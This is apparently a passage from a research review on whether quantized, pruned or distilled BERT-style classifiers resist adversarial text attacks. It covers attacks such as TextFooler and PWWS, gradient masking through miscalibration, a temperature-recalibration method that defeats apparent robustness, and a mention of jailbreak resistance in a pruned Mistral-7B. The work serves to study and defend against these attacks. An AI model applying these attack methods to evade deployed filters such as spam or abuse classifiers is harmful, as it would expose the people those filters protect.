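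Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training examples too closely, and that the compressed model overfits again when it is trained further, but they didn't test this. Their results are evidence against a simpler explanation, that storing numbers coarsely makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The fine-tuned, distilled and quantization-aware models also run in 8 bits, and all three were slightly easier to fool than the original. The gain appears only when training has not adapted the weights to the rounding. The attack also made only 2% more queries against the rounded model, which is odd because a failing attack normally tries every word it can. The rounding may therefore have hampered TextFooler more than it helped BERT.

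The order of distillation and quantization matters for the same reason. Distillation is a form of training, so if it comes last, it adjusts the weights to bring the rounded model's outputs back close to the teacher's. The model regains nearly all its clean accuracy but loses its robustness. Quantizing last leaves the rounding uncorrected. BERT-of-Theseus, trained with a distillation loss and then quantized, scored 36.5% under attack and 80.2% on ordinary text, and ran 3.6 times as fast as the original BERT. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend pruning or replacing layers with a distillation loss first, then quantizing if the application needs both speed and robustness.

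Li, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Pruning*, retested this recipe while removing about 30% of BERT's weights, and the classifier became less robust than it was before compression. They report applying the recipe to a sturdier BERT, made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies. Under TextFooler on SST-2, this model scored 30.4% before compression and 25.7% after. An ordinary BERT scored 12.7%, so comparing the compressed model with that one makes the recipe appear to improve robustness. On IMDb, the recipe lowered the sturdier model's score from 44.4% to 24.6% under attack and from 95.2% to 85.4% on unaltered reviews.

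### Three attacks on quantized BERT and DistilBERT

Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, report that quantization improved robustness on more data and under more attacks. They applied 8-bit post-training quantization to BERT and DistilBERT classifiers fine-tuned on SST-2 and on Emotion, a set of tweets labelled by feeling. BERT shrank from 418 megabytes to 173 and DistilBERT from 256 to 132, while clean accuracy on these two data sets fell by at most 0.7 points. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS and PSO (particle swarm optimization), which keeps a population of altered texts and moves them step by step towards the most damaging ones found so far. The table gives after-attack accuracy on 1,000 test texts.

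| Data and model | TextFooler | PSO | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 6.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| SST-2, quantized BERT | 27.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 3.7% | 7.0% | 14.2% |
| SST-2, quantized DistilBERT | 27.0% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| Emotion, BERT | 2.0% | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Emotion, quantized BERT | 19.9% | 13.5% | 29.3% |
| Emotion, DistilBERT | 1.5% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Emotion, quantized DistilBERT | 15.7% | 9.7% | 27.3% |

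Quantized models had higher after-attack accuracy than their unquantized versions in all twelve comparisons, by 18.7 points on average. In one example, an attack changed "a refreshingly novel ride" to "a refreshfully novel twit". BERT then classified the review as negative, while the quantized BERT still classified it as positive. The average gain was 20 points for BERT and 17 for DistilBERT. Neshaei and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may have gained less because it is already compressed.

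They also compared quantization with adversarial training, for which they ran TextFooler on a tenth of the training data. On Emotion, the adversarially trained BERT scored 5.3% under TextFooler and the quantized one 19.9%. On MR, another set of film reviews, BERT scored 5.3% with neither method, 18.7% with adversarial training and 41.7% with quantization. However, they used a light form of adversarial training and didn't try the kind that shifts embeddings.

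How they ran the attacks is a bigger problem. They describe generating the altered texts first, then giving the same texts to the original and the quantized model. If they built those texts against the original, the quantized model faced only a transfer attack, so its higher scores may overstate its robustness. They attribute the gain to lower precision making a model less sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' results for retrained 8-bit models.

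### Compressed models of program code

Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025), in *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, found that compression usually made models less robust. They tested three models trained on program code: CodeBERT, which is built like BERT; CodeGPT, a text generator; and PLBART, which combines an encoder with a generator. Each model was tested on three Java tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), finding security flaws, and summarizing code in words.

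They pruned 40% to 45% of CodeBERT's weights, depending on the task, and separately quantized the models to 8 bits after training. For distillation, they used Compressor, which first searches for a small architecture to serve as the student. Compressor works only with encoders on classification tasks, so they distilled only CodeBERT.

All four attacks (ALERT, BeamAttack, MHM and WIR-Random) rename identifiers, which are the names a programmer gives to variables and functions. In one case, ALERT replaced "serialVersionUID" with "a56565" and made other changes, and CodeBERT then missed a flaw it had caught before. The attacks differ in how they choose which names to change and what to replace them with. The table gives attack success rates for CodeBERT.

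| Task and version | ALERT | BeamAttack | MHM | WIR-Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, original | 15.9% | 20.5% | 24.1% | 22.0% |
| Clones, pruned | 16.8% | 21.1% | 35.5% | 37.5% |
| Clones, quantized | 9.7% | 8.2% | 33.4% | 29.5% |
| Clones, distilled | 97.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| Flaws, original | 7.6% | 7.0% | 47.6% | 40.9% |
| Flaws, pruned | 17.7% | 15.8% | 48.7% | 58.2% |
| Flaws, quantized | 37.4% | 44.1% | 50.1% | 44.1% |
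| Flaws, distilled | 56.9% | 55.0% | 83.8% | 72.2% |

The distilled CodeBERT had the same clean accuracy as the original, 96% on clones and 98% on flaws, yet the attacks overturned about 95% of its correct answers on clones. It was also the smallest model, at 22 megabytes, compared with 232 for the quantized model and 476 for the original. The pruned model saved no space, because this kind of pruning only sets weights to zero. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of extreme shrinking, and it is weak evidence about a student like DistilBERT, which keeps more than half of its teacher's parameters.

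Across all models and tasks, quantized models were harder to fool than the originals in 22% of 36 comparisons, and pruned models in 12%. Six of the eight comparisons that favored quantization come from clone detection under ALERT and BeamAttack, where quantization lowered the attack success rate for all three models by 6 to 12 percentage points. It raised the rate for all three under the other two attacks on the same task. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. MHM's success rate against the original CodeBERT on clone detection is 24.1% in one chart and 34.1% in another, and its rate against the pruned version is 35.5% or 48.7%, so it is unclear how much pruning hurts in that case.

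The results on code are good evidence that a compressed model can keep its clean accuracy and still become much easier to fool, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a prose classifier such as a spam filter. CodeBERT, like BERT, receives a sequence of tokens, and attacks on both find influential words and replace them. However, renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, so the attacker can use almost any new name, while TextFooler has to find a synonym. A variable also tends to occur several times, so one renaming changes the text in several places.

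### Other tests of quantized models in 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' experiment with a current encoder and ordinary text. The nearest tests give mixed results. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compares twelve code-generating models before and after quantization by changing characters, words and sentences in the prompts. The quantized model was more robust in 51.6% of cases and the original in 42.9%, a fairly small difference. *GenoArmory* (2025) reports attacks on classifiers of DNA sequences. Quantization lowered the attack success rate, more for TextFooler than for BERT-Attack, but the reduction was large for DNABERT-2 and minimal for another model.

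Two further studies used random errors instead of attacks. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (2025) tests recurrent networks on texts with corrupted characters. At higher precision, classifiers that compare how probable a text is under each class coped better with the noise than ordinary classifiers, but at low precision they were more vulnerable to it. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), 4-bit quantization did not worsen the performance of the language model LLaMA-3-8B on prompts containing typos, slang or emojis. Random errors aren't chosen to exploit a model's weak points, so a model can tolerate them and still fail under TextFooler.

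### Learning which weights to remove

Pruning usually keeps the weights that matter most for accuracy, but Zheng and colleagues looked for those that matter for resisting attack. They started from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains much smaller ones, called winning tickets, that can match its accuracy when trained alone. Their method finds "robust tickets" in four steps.

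1. Fine-tune BERT on the task, then hold its weights θ fixed.
2. Attach a mask value to each weight in BERT's layers, and train only the masks m, to minimise

   average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; m ⊙ θ), y) ] + λ · R(m)

Here m ⊙ θ is each weight multiplied by its mask. The first term is the usual adversarial training objective on shifted embeddings. R(m) is the average probability that a mask is not zero, so a higher λ prunes more.
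3. Remove the weights with the lowest mask scores, up to the share the developer wants to prune.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their values before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the pruned network without attacks.

The awkward step is the second, because a mask that can only be 0 or 1 has no gradient to follow. Zheng and colleagues instead draw a random number s between 0 and 1, with a learnable score that makes high or low draws more likely, and then stretch and clip it:

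m = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Draws below about 0.08 become exactly 0, and draws above about 0.92 become exactly 1. Between those values, the mask varies smoothly, so training can push the score up or down. By the end of training, more than 90% of the masks on SST-2 were very close to 0 or 1.

The table shows after-attack accuracy under TextFooler. The percentages in the headings are the share of weights removed in the pruned models.

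| Model | IMDb (20%) | AG News (40%) | SST-2 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unpruned | 12.2% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Pruned for accuracy | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.1% |
| Pruned at random | 7.4% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| FreeLB, unpruned | 27.2% | 24.3% | 14.4% |
| Robust ticket | 55.6% | 28.5% | 26.7% |

The clean accuracy of the robust tickets stayed within 1.1 points of BERT's. Zheng and colleagues tried many levels of pruning and reported the most robust result, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit, but the gains on IMDb and SST-2 are too large to be explained by this selection. The adversarial term is essential, since masks learned without it gave 5.4% accuracy under attack on IMDb. Adversarial training combined with ordinary magnitude pruning gave 15.1%.

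Removing weights may account for only part of the benefit. In another test, Zheng and colleagues kept BERT at full size but randomly reset the weights that the mask would have removed. After longer fine-tuning, this model scored 27.5% on SST-2, slightly above the robust ticket, so erasing what those weights had learned in pretraining was enough on that dataset. On IMDb it scored only 18.6%, far below the robust ticket.

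### How much can robust pruning remove?

A robust ticket has zeros scattered through its weights, which saves storage but not computation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) therefore masked whole attention heads and neurons. They found that the set of heads and neurons to keep stabilizes within the first 15% to 30% of one pass through the training data, so they stopped adversarial training there, pruned, and fine-tuned normally. Their models had 19% to 32% fewer parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained 7 to 13 times as fast as with standard adversarial training. After-attack accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.8% to 63.8% on IMDb, from 28.6% to 41.0% on AG News and from 17.9% to 28.8% on SST-2. An unpruned BERT trained with FreeLB scored about the same on SST-2, at 29.4%.

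A developer building several classifiers would still have to repeat the search for each. In *ORTicket*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched once, while BERT was learning to predict missing words, and reused the result for five tasks. Under TextFooler attacks, the pruned BERT scored 61.6% on IMDb and 43.0% on AG News, and its clean accuracy was at most 0.8 points below the full model's. When the search did not include adversarial training, the pruned model scored 25.3% on IMDb under attack, below the unpruned BERT's 28.4%.

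The same research group at Fudan University produced all three methods, so the retest by Li, Lei and colleagues at other institutions is valuable. With about 30% of the weights removed, the original robust tickets scored 55.7% on IMDb and 28.9% on SST-2, close to the published figures. With 87.5% removed, they scored 6.5% and 7.8%, below an ordinary unpruned BERT. The method works for light pruning, but a developer would probably have to remove more weights than that to fit the model on a phone.

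Li, Lei and colleagues got further by not retraining at all. Starting from their averaged BERT, they prune one layer at a time and try to keep its output close to what it was. For each weight w, they compute

w² / [H⁻¹]

where H is calculated from the layer's inputs on a small sample of texts, and [H⁻¹] is the diagonal entry of its inverse that belongs to that weight. They remove the weight with the lowest value and adjust the others to make up for it. A large weight can go early if its neighbours can take over its work. Each layer also corrects for errors that pruning caused in the layers before it.

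Pruning half the weights raised after-attack accuracy on SST-2 from 30.4% to 43.1%. With 87.5% of the weights gone, it was still 37.6%, although clean accuracy had fallen from 91.4% to 85.6%. Removing half the weights by magnitude and retraining the model instead gave an after-attack accuracy of 4.8%. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that retraining removes a compressed model's robustness, but the two pruning methods also select different weights, which could explain some of the gap. Retraining can't always be harmful, since robust tickets go through ordinary fine-tuning after pruning.

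*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) prunes Mistral-7B, a text-generating model, to make it resist jailbreaks. Four kinds of jailbreak drew unsafe answers from the original model in 46% to 54% of attempts. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced this to 1% to 22%.

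## Can a compressed classifier look robust because the attack is weak?

A weak attack can make any classifier look robust, whether or not it is compressed. TextFooler and similar attacks use the classifier's output probabilities to decide which words to change. If those probabilities barely change after an edit, the attack can miss texts that would fool the classifier. Researchers call this masking. Raina, Tan and colleagues used masking to triple a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler without changing the label it gave any text (*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, 2024). Masking may also explain why post-training quantization seems to make BERT harder to fool, but there is little evidence for this.

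### How an attack loses its signal

A filter might give a message raw scores of 2 for abuse and 0 for ordinary chat, which softmax turns into an abuse probability of 0.881. If an attacker deletes one word and the scores become 1.5 and 0, the probability falls to 0.818, so the attacker learns that the word matters.

Now suppose the developer divides every score by 0.05 before applying softmax. The gaps between the scores become 40 and 30, and the two probabilities fall short of 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, both round to exactly 1, so the attacker can't tell this word from one that has no effect. But dividing both scores by the same positive number never changes which is larger, so every text keeps its label and the decision boundary, which separates texts with different labels, doesn't move.

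Besides losing the word ranking, the attacker can no longer tell which replacements help. When a replacement doesn't flip the label, TextFooler keeps it only if it lowers the probability of the correct label. Suppose two replacements each narrow the original gap by 1.1, so together they take it from 2 to −0.2 and flip the label. Without the rescaling, the first replacement lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.711, so TextFooler keeps it and then finds the second. With the rescaling, the remaining gap of 0.9 becomes 18, the probability still rounds to 1, and TextFooler discards the replacement. It discards the other one for the same reason and never tries the pair.

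The wrong label's probability still shows the effect of deleting the word. It rises from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and 32-bit numbers can represent both values. If the service returns them unrounded, an attacker can take their logarithms to recover the gaps of 40 and 30. TextFooler misses this effect because it uses only the correct label's probability until the label changes.

### Tripling a score by rescaling

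Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa with one-sentence film reviews, using a temperature to rescale the model's scores. Small temperatures made it overconfident, raising its average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98%. Large temperatures made it so underconfident that it gave almost every label a probability of 50%. Clean accuracy was 89.0% throughout. The table shows accuracy after attack. DeepWordBug attacks by misspelling words.

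| Version of DeBERTa | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Overconfident | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, attack recalibrated | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| Underconfident | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Underconfident, attack recalibrated | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4%, and recalibration, explained below, removed the whole gain. Overconfidence also raised accuracy for BERT on the same reviews, from 21.0% to 45.8%, and for DeBERTa on AG News, from 31.6% to 84.8%.

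Raina and colleagues also tested their explanation for the attack's failure by comparing TextFooler's ranking of the words in each review before and after they made the model overconfident. The average rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so TextFooler was often changing the wrong words first.

A developer can accidentally train a model that only looks robust. Raina and colleagues tried Danskin's Descent Direction, a form of adversarial training that had shown promise on images. The resulting model scored 56.5% under TextFooler, but only 18.4% once they recalibrated the attack. They traced the model's overconfidence to gradient normalization, which scales every training update to the same length. Adding gradient normalization to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, gave 47.2% before recalibration and 18.8% after.

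Adversarial training can bring small robustness gains that appear to be real. Without gradient normalization, FreeLB scored 19.5% under TextFooler and a similar method scored 19.9%, about two points above the original 17.8%. Recalibration left both scores unchanged.

### Recalibrating the attack

To recalibrate an overconfident model, the attacker needs its raw scores and some ordinary texts with known labels. The attacker looks for the temperature that makes the true labels most probable:

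Tₐ = the value of T that minimises Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; T)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its true label and p the model's probability after dividing its scores by the temperature T. The attacker runs TextFooler on a copy of the model that uses this temperature, then submits the altered texts to the original model. Since the temperature never changes the predicted label, any text that fools the copy also fools the original.

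This simple method didn't work on the underconfident model. Raina and colleagues instead had to search for the temperature at which an attack did the most damage, running DeepWordBug on a validation set at each temperature they tried. The search is slower, and an online service might notice so many similar queries, whereas the simple method sends only ordinary texts.

Raina and colleagues recommend recalibration for every test of robustness. It barely affects a model with normal confidence. For example, the original DeBERTa went from 17.82% to 17.80% under TextFooler. So ordinary differences in confidence probably don't explain the small gaps between distilled students and their teachers.

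They also found that training at a high temperature can actually make a model more robust. Under recalibrated TextFooler attacks, DeBERTa scored 26.8% with gradient normalization and a training temperature of 200, compared with 18.8% at a temperature of 1. Clean accuracy fell by one point. The researchers suggest that high-temperature training pushes the classes' raw scores further apart, which makes the label harder to flip. That can't be the whole explanation, because recalibration shrinks the gaps again, and they leave a full account to future work. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. The method helped there only when they trained on 10,000 articles instead of the full set.

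### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

Distillation was once a popular defence. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation for image classifiers. The developer trains a network, records its softened probabilities at a high temperature such as 20, and trains a second network on them at the same temperature. The developer then runs the second network at a temperature of 1. Both networks are the same size, so the method doesn't compress the model. According to Khan, Sha and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, the aim was to smooth the network's response so that small changes to an image would hardly affect its output.

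Carlini and Wagner showed the same year that defensive distillation protected networks largely by hiding gradients from the attack. When they slightly modified the attack to recover those gradients, it succeeded. Khan and colleagues write that defensively distilled networks have no advantage over ordinary ones against this kind of attack.

*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (Soll, Hinz and colleagues, 2019) tested defensive distillation on small convolutional networks that sorted news items into four topics and Amazon film reviews into good and bad. The attack uses gradients to rank the words, then deletes, inserts or replaces words until the label flips. The table gives the range across four distillation temperatures from 10 to 40.

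| Measure | News, ordinary | News, distilled | Reviews, ordinary | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success rate | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average changes per text | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
| Fooled by transferred texts | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

The defence lowered clean accuracy on the reviews by at least six points and the attack's success rate by at most 2.3 points. Soll and colleagues suggest that masking matters less for their attack because it uses gradients only to find important words, while image attacks add them to the input. Raina and colleagues later showed that a bad word ranking can severely weaken TextFooler, so this can't be true of every text attack. The attack in the 2019 test may have been less affected because it keeps editing in each round,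 whereas TextFooler discards any replacement that brings no visible progress. That would fit the small rise in the number of changes.

Ordinary distillation, the kind used to make small classifiers, shouldn't cause this sort of masking. Its soft loss is zero when the gaps between the student's raw scores match the teacher's, so minimizing it doesn't push those gaps beyond the teacher's.

### Is the quantization gain real?

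In Xu and colleagues' test on MNLI, post-training quantization raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.1% to 40.2%, but fine-tuning then removed the gain. They propose regularization as the explanation, but masking would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show which is right. With masking, rounding might distort the model's scores enough to misdirect the attack, and further training would then repair the scores so that they could guide it again.

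The number of queries can't distinguish robustness from masking either. It rose by only 2%, and by 6% on SST-2, but a failed attack takes more queries in both cases, so both explanations predict a larger increase. Xu and colleagues count the queries made to complete an attack, which may leave out failed attacks. The short texts would also limit the difference. The small increase is therefore a reason to check the measurement.

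The loyalty scores are a little more informative. The rounded model chose the same label as the original BERT on 89.6% of the texts, the second-highest among the nine compressed models in the main comparison, but its probability loyalty was the lowest of the nine, at 80.8. Masking would require this pattern, in which most labels stay the same while the probabilities shift. However, probability loyalty doesn't show whether the model became more or less confident. It also doesn't track robustness closely. A pruned, distilled and quantized BERT had a probability loyalty of 86.3 and still scored 38.4% under attack.

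The retrained 8-bit models showed no gain in robustness, so any masking probably comes from score errors that training can correct. Masking may also explain why the pruned BERT of Li, Lei and colleagues became more robust when they compressed it without retraining.

Three tests could separate masking from regularization:

- **Recalibration.** Fit one temperature to the quantized model, as Raina and colleagues did, and repeat the attack. If accuracy falls from 40% to near 8%, the gain was an illusion. If it doesn't fall, noisy scores could still be misleading the attack, since a temperature can't remove noise.
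- **Transfer attacks.** Build altered texts against the original BERT and give them to the quantized one. Such texts usually do less damage than a direct attack, so if they do more, the direct attack is failing to find texts that would work.
- **Adapted attacks.** Use the original BERT's probabilities to choose the words and replacements, and query the quantized model only for its label. An attack that needs only labels from the start would also avoid the masked probabilities.

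The transfer test exposed masking in the overconfident model that Raina and colleagues made with Danskin's Descent Direction. It scored 61.1% under a direct PWWS attack but only 50.0% on texts that PWWS had built against the ordinary DeBERTa. The model trained at a high temperature, which kept its gain after recalibration, showed the normal pattern, with 31.5% under direct attack and 47.5% on transferred texts. The test can reveal masking without showing its full extent, since recalibration lowered the overconfident model's score to 23.1%, far below its 50.0% on transferred texts.

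If the quantized BERT stayed robust in all three tests, masking would be an unlikely explanation. That still wouldn't prove the regularization account, which also predicts that rounding narrows the gap between accuracy on training texts and on new ones. Xu and colleagues report neither that comparison nor any of the three tests.

### When the altered text means something else

A masked model looks more robust than it is, but an attack can also make a model look less robust by counting altered texts whose meaning has changed as successes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two leading synonym attacks. They found that the altered texts often didn't keep the original meaning and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits to better preserve meaning and grammar, the attack success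 rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

Human evaluations of an attack depend heavily on what the judges are asked. Jin and colleagues asked whether each TextFooler sentence was similar to its original. Morris and colleagues object that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. They propose asking judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the edits preserve the meaning. As *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) summarizes their framework, a realistic attack should also produce text that is grammatical, resembles the original in spelling and doesn't arouse suspicion. A synonym from Shakespeare's English would arouse suspicion in an academic paper, for example.

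Loose similarity thresholds are part of the problem. Another problem is that TextFooler's sentence check, in the pseudocode that Jin and colleagues published, compares each new version with the previous altered version instead of the original text, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a large one.

Tighter thresholds may not be enough. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) argues that the main problem is how attacks generate replacement words. Even the stricter version of TextFooler often produced ungrammatical word forms, because its grammar checker couldn't detect wrong verb endings. The paper also notes earlier doubts about sentence encoders, after an experiment that replaced words with antonyms while keeping the sentence embeddings as similar as possible.

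The evidence in *Double Perturbation* (2021) is less damning. Annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, and it stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the texts that the researchers had constructed to be vulnerable to a swap. Most swaps were therefore valid, but an invalid rate of 15% to 29% would be enough to obscure the differences of a few points between many students and their teachers.

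Invalid texts affect some models' scores more than others. If a word swap turns a favourable review into a hostile one, the test counts a classifier as fooled if it correctly changes its label, and as robust if it ignores the new word. A compressed model that had become less sensitive to certain words could therefore score higher under attack because it misses changes in meaning.

### One test set or one for each model?

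Attacking each model separately is closest to what a determined attacker would do, but the models then face different texts. A model that is harder to fool may also face more distorted texts. On AG News, Jin and colleagues' attack changed 22.0% of the words in texts aimed at BERT, and the altered texts had an average sentence similarity of 0.57 to the originals. For a convolutional network, the attack changed 15.2% of the words, and the average similarity was 0.76. More of BERT's errors may therefore be on texts whose meaning had changed.

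With a shared test set, every model gets the same texts, and people need to check their validity only once. But the results depend heavily on which model the attack targeted when building the texts. If it targeted the original BERT, BERT gets nearly all of them wrong by construction, while its compressed version faces only a transfer attack. Pooling texts built against several models, as Li, Rashid and colleagues did, spreads this disadvantage across those models but doesn't remove it.

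Neshaei and colleagues found that quantization helps against three attacks, but they may have generated the adversarial texts against the original model and then tested both models on them. If so, masking can't explain the gain, because the attacks never used the quantized model's probabilities. But an attack like TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which often leaves the text just past the original model's decision boundary. Almost any change to the weights could cause some of these texts to be classified correctly again.

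To measure this effect, Soll and colleagues retrained their ordinary networks from scratch as a control, with no defence, and gave them texts that had fooled the first versions. The retrained networks misclassified only 36.9% of the altered news items and 25.0% of the altered reviews. Quantized BERT still misclassified 73% of the SST-2 reviews that TextFooler had attacked. The models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a second copy of BERT, fine-tuned with a different random seed and never quantized, might have shown much the same gain as quantized BERT did.

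## Why would a smaller classifier be easier to fool?

A smaller classifier might be easier to fool because it lacks the capacity to handle both clean and altered texts, because it copies flaws from its teacher, or because it relies more on superficial cues, such as how many words two sentences share. The third explanation has the most evidence, although none of it comes from actual attacks. Capacity seems to matter mainly when developers train a classifier to resist attacks, and smaller classifiers don't seem to get most of their weaknesses from their teachers.

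### The argument from capacity

The idea that robustness requires capacity comes from research on images. In a simplified example, each training image is a point on a page, and a straight line separates the two classes. A box around each point contains every altered version of the image that an attacker could make. The line may cut through some of these boxes, so a robust classifier needs a boundary that bends around them, which requires a more complex network.

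Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this argument in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and tested it on handwritten digits by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. With ordinary training, larger networks were harder to fool with a simple attack that changes every pixel in a single step. Size mattered more when the researchers trained the networks on images altered by a stronger attack, which takes many small steps. Small networks trained this way gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify accurately with ordinary training.

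*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a network needs more capacity to fit a training set and all its allowed alterations than to fit the training set alone. However, a network with enough capacity can still fail to train. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that researchers have made small, robust networks by pruning large ones, so adversarial training of a small network can miss weights that would make it robust. The paper recommends starting with slight alterations and gradually making them larger. In text, Zheng and colleagues also obtained robust networks, called robust tickets, by pruning BERT, as long as most of the weights remained.

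Without adversarial training, larger image networks aren't reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) scaled a network by factors from 0.5 to 2 and found that an intermediate size was the most robust. With adversarial training, robustness generally rose with size. Some of the apparent benefit of size may also disappear under stronger attacks. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), wider networks resisted attacks that follow gradients, apparently because their gradients were smaller, but they had no real advantage against a stronger attack. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks harmed a 1.5-megabyte network about as much as a 512.6-megabyte one, though the two also differed in design.

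### Size and robustness in language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran a much broader test on text in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024, updated 2025). They made classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six tasks included spotting spam, rating IMDb reviews and choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. Their main attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses gradients to choose ten tokens, usually gibberish, to add to the end of a text.

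For models without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On IMDb, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to pick the longer of two words. Among Qwen2.5 models, size helped somewhat on IMDb and the harmlessness task, did not help on spam, and did not clearly help when the task was to choose the more helpful conversation.

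Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers over many rounds on a mixture of clean and attacked texts, adding 200 newly attacked texts to the pool in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. Models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it.

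These results count against a strict version of the capacity argument. The smallest Pythia model, with about a ninth of DistilBERT's parameters, could still learn to resist a known attack. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved during the training. But when Howe and colleagues changed the attack by inserting the gibberish near the end of the text instead of at the very end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. None of the models coped reliably with gibberish at the start.

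None of these models were compressed, and appending gibberish is quite different from swapping synonyms. The best evidence on synonym swaps is still Xu and colleagues' comparison of six-layer versions of BERT, in which robustness depended on how each model was trained.

### Does the student copy its teacher's flaws?

Xu and colleagues found that a distilled model withstood TextFooler better than a model of the same size trained without a teacher, which would not be expected if students got their weaknesses from their teachers. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) made the same comparison using test sets on which superficial cues fail. They trained BERT and T5 models of several sizes on text, along with image classifiers, and each time compared a teacher, a student distilled from it, and a model of the student's size trained without a teacher. They repeated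 this for ordinary training and for eight methods meant to reduce reliance on cues.

On the difficult text sets, teachers typically scored up to five points higher than their students, but the distilled and undistilled small models scored within about a point of each other. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary test data, and Cheng and colleagues describe the distilled models as more biased because this widened the accuracy gap between ordinary and difficult data. Still, the distilled small model is better than the undistilled one on ordinary texts and about as good on difficult ones.

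The students also often disagreed with their teachers on the difficult texts, and were sometimes right where their teachers were wrong. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. For the smallest student under ordinary training, a larger teacher widened the gap between ordinary and difficult data from 6.5 points to 8.1.

Copying the teacher more closely seems to help slightly, which is some evidence that the teacher is not the source of the problem. Averaged over text and images, teachers scored 7.3 points higher than their students on difficult data. Starting the student from the teacher's weights narrowed the gap to 6.5 points, and distilling in stages through models of intermediate size narrowed it to 5.9. Better training data helped most, narrowing it to 5.4. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image models.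 When the training data contained misleading cues, simple distillation sometimes produced students that did little better than guessing, while a method that aligned student and teacher more closely remained fairly stable.

Student models may still inherit particular weaknesses from their teachers, as Guo and colleagues' transfer test suggested. A teacher trained to resist attacks might also pass on some of its robustness.

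### What challenge sets measure

A superficial cue is a pattern that often goes with the right label in the training data without being the reason for it. In MNLI, a second sentence that repeats most of the first one's words usually follows from the first, so a classifier can score well by counting shared words. A challenge set contains texts on which such a cue gives the wrong answer.

HANS is the standard challenge set for MNLI models. According to *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced it, models that rely on its cues are guaranteed to fail. As *SesameBERT* (2019) explains, it targets three shortcuts and merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment". These invented pairs illustrate the shortcuts:

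- **Lexical overlap:** "The lawyer was thanked by the student" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the student", although every important word is the same.
- **Subsequence:** "The singer near the guards smiled" doesn't imply "The guards smiled", although those words appear next to each other in the first sentence.
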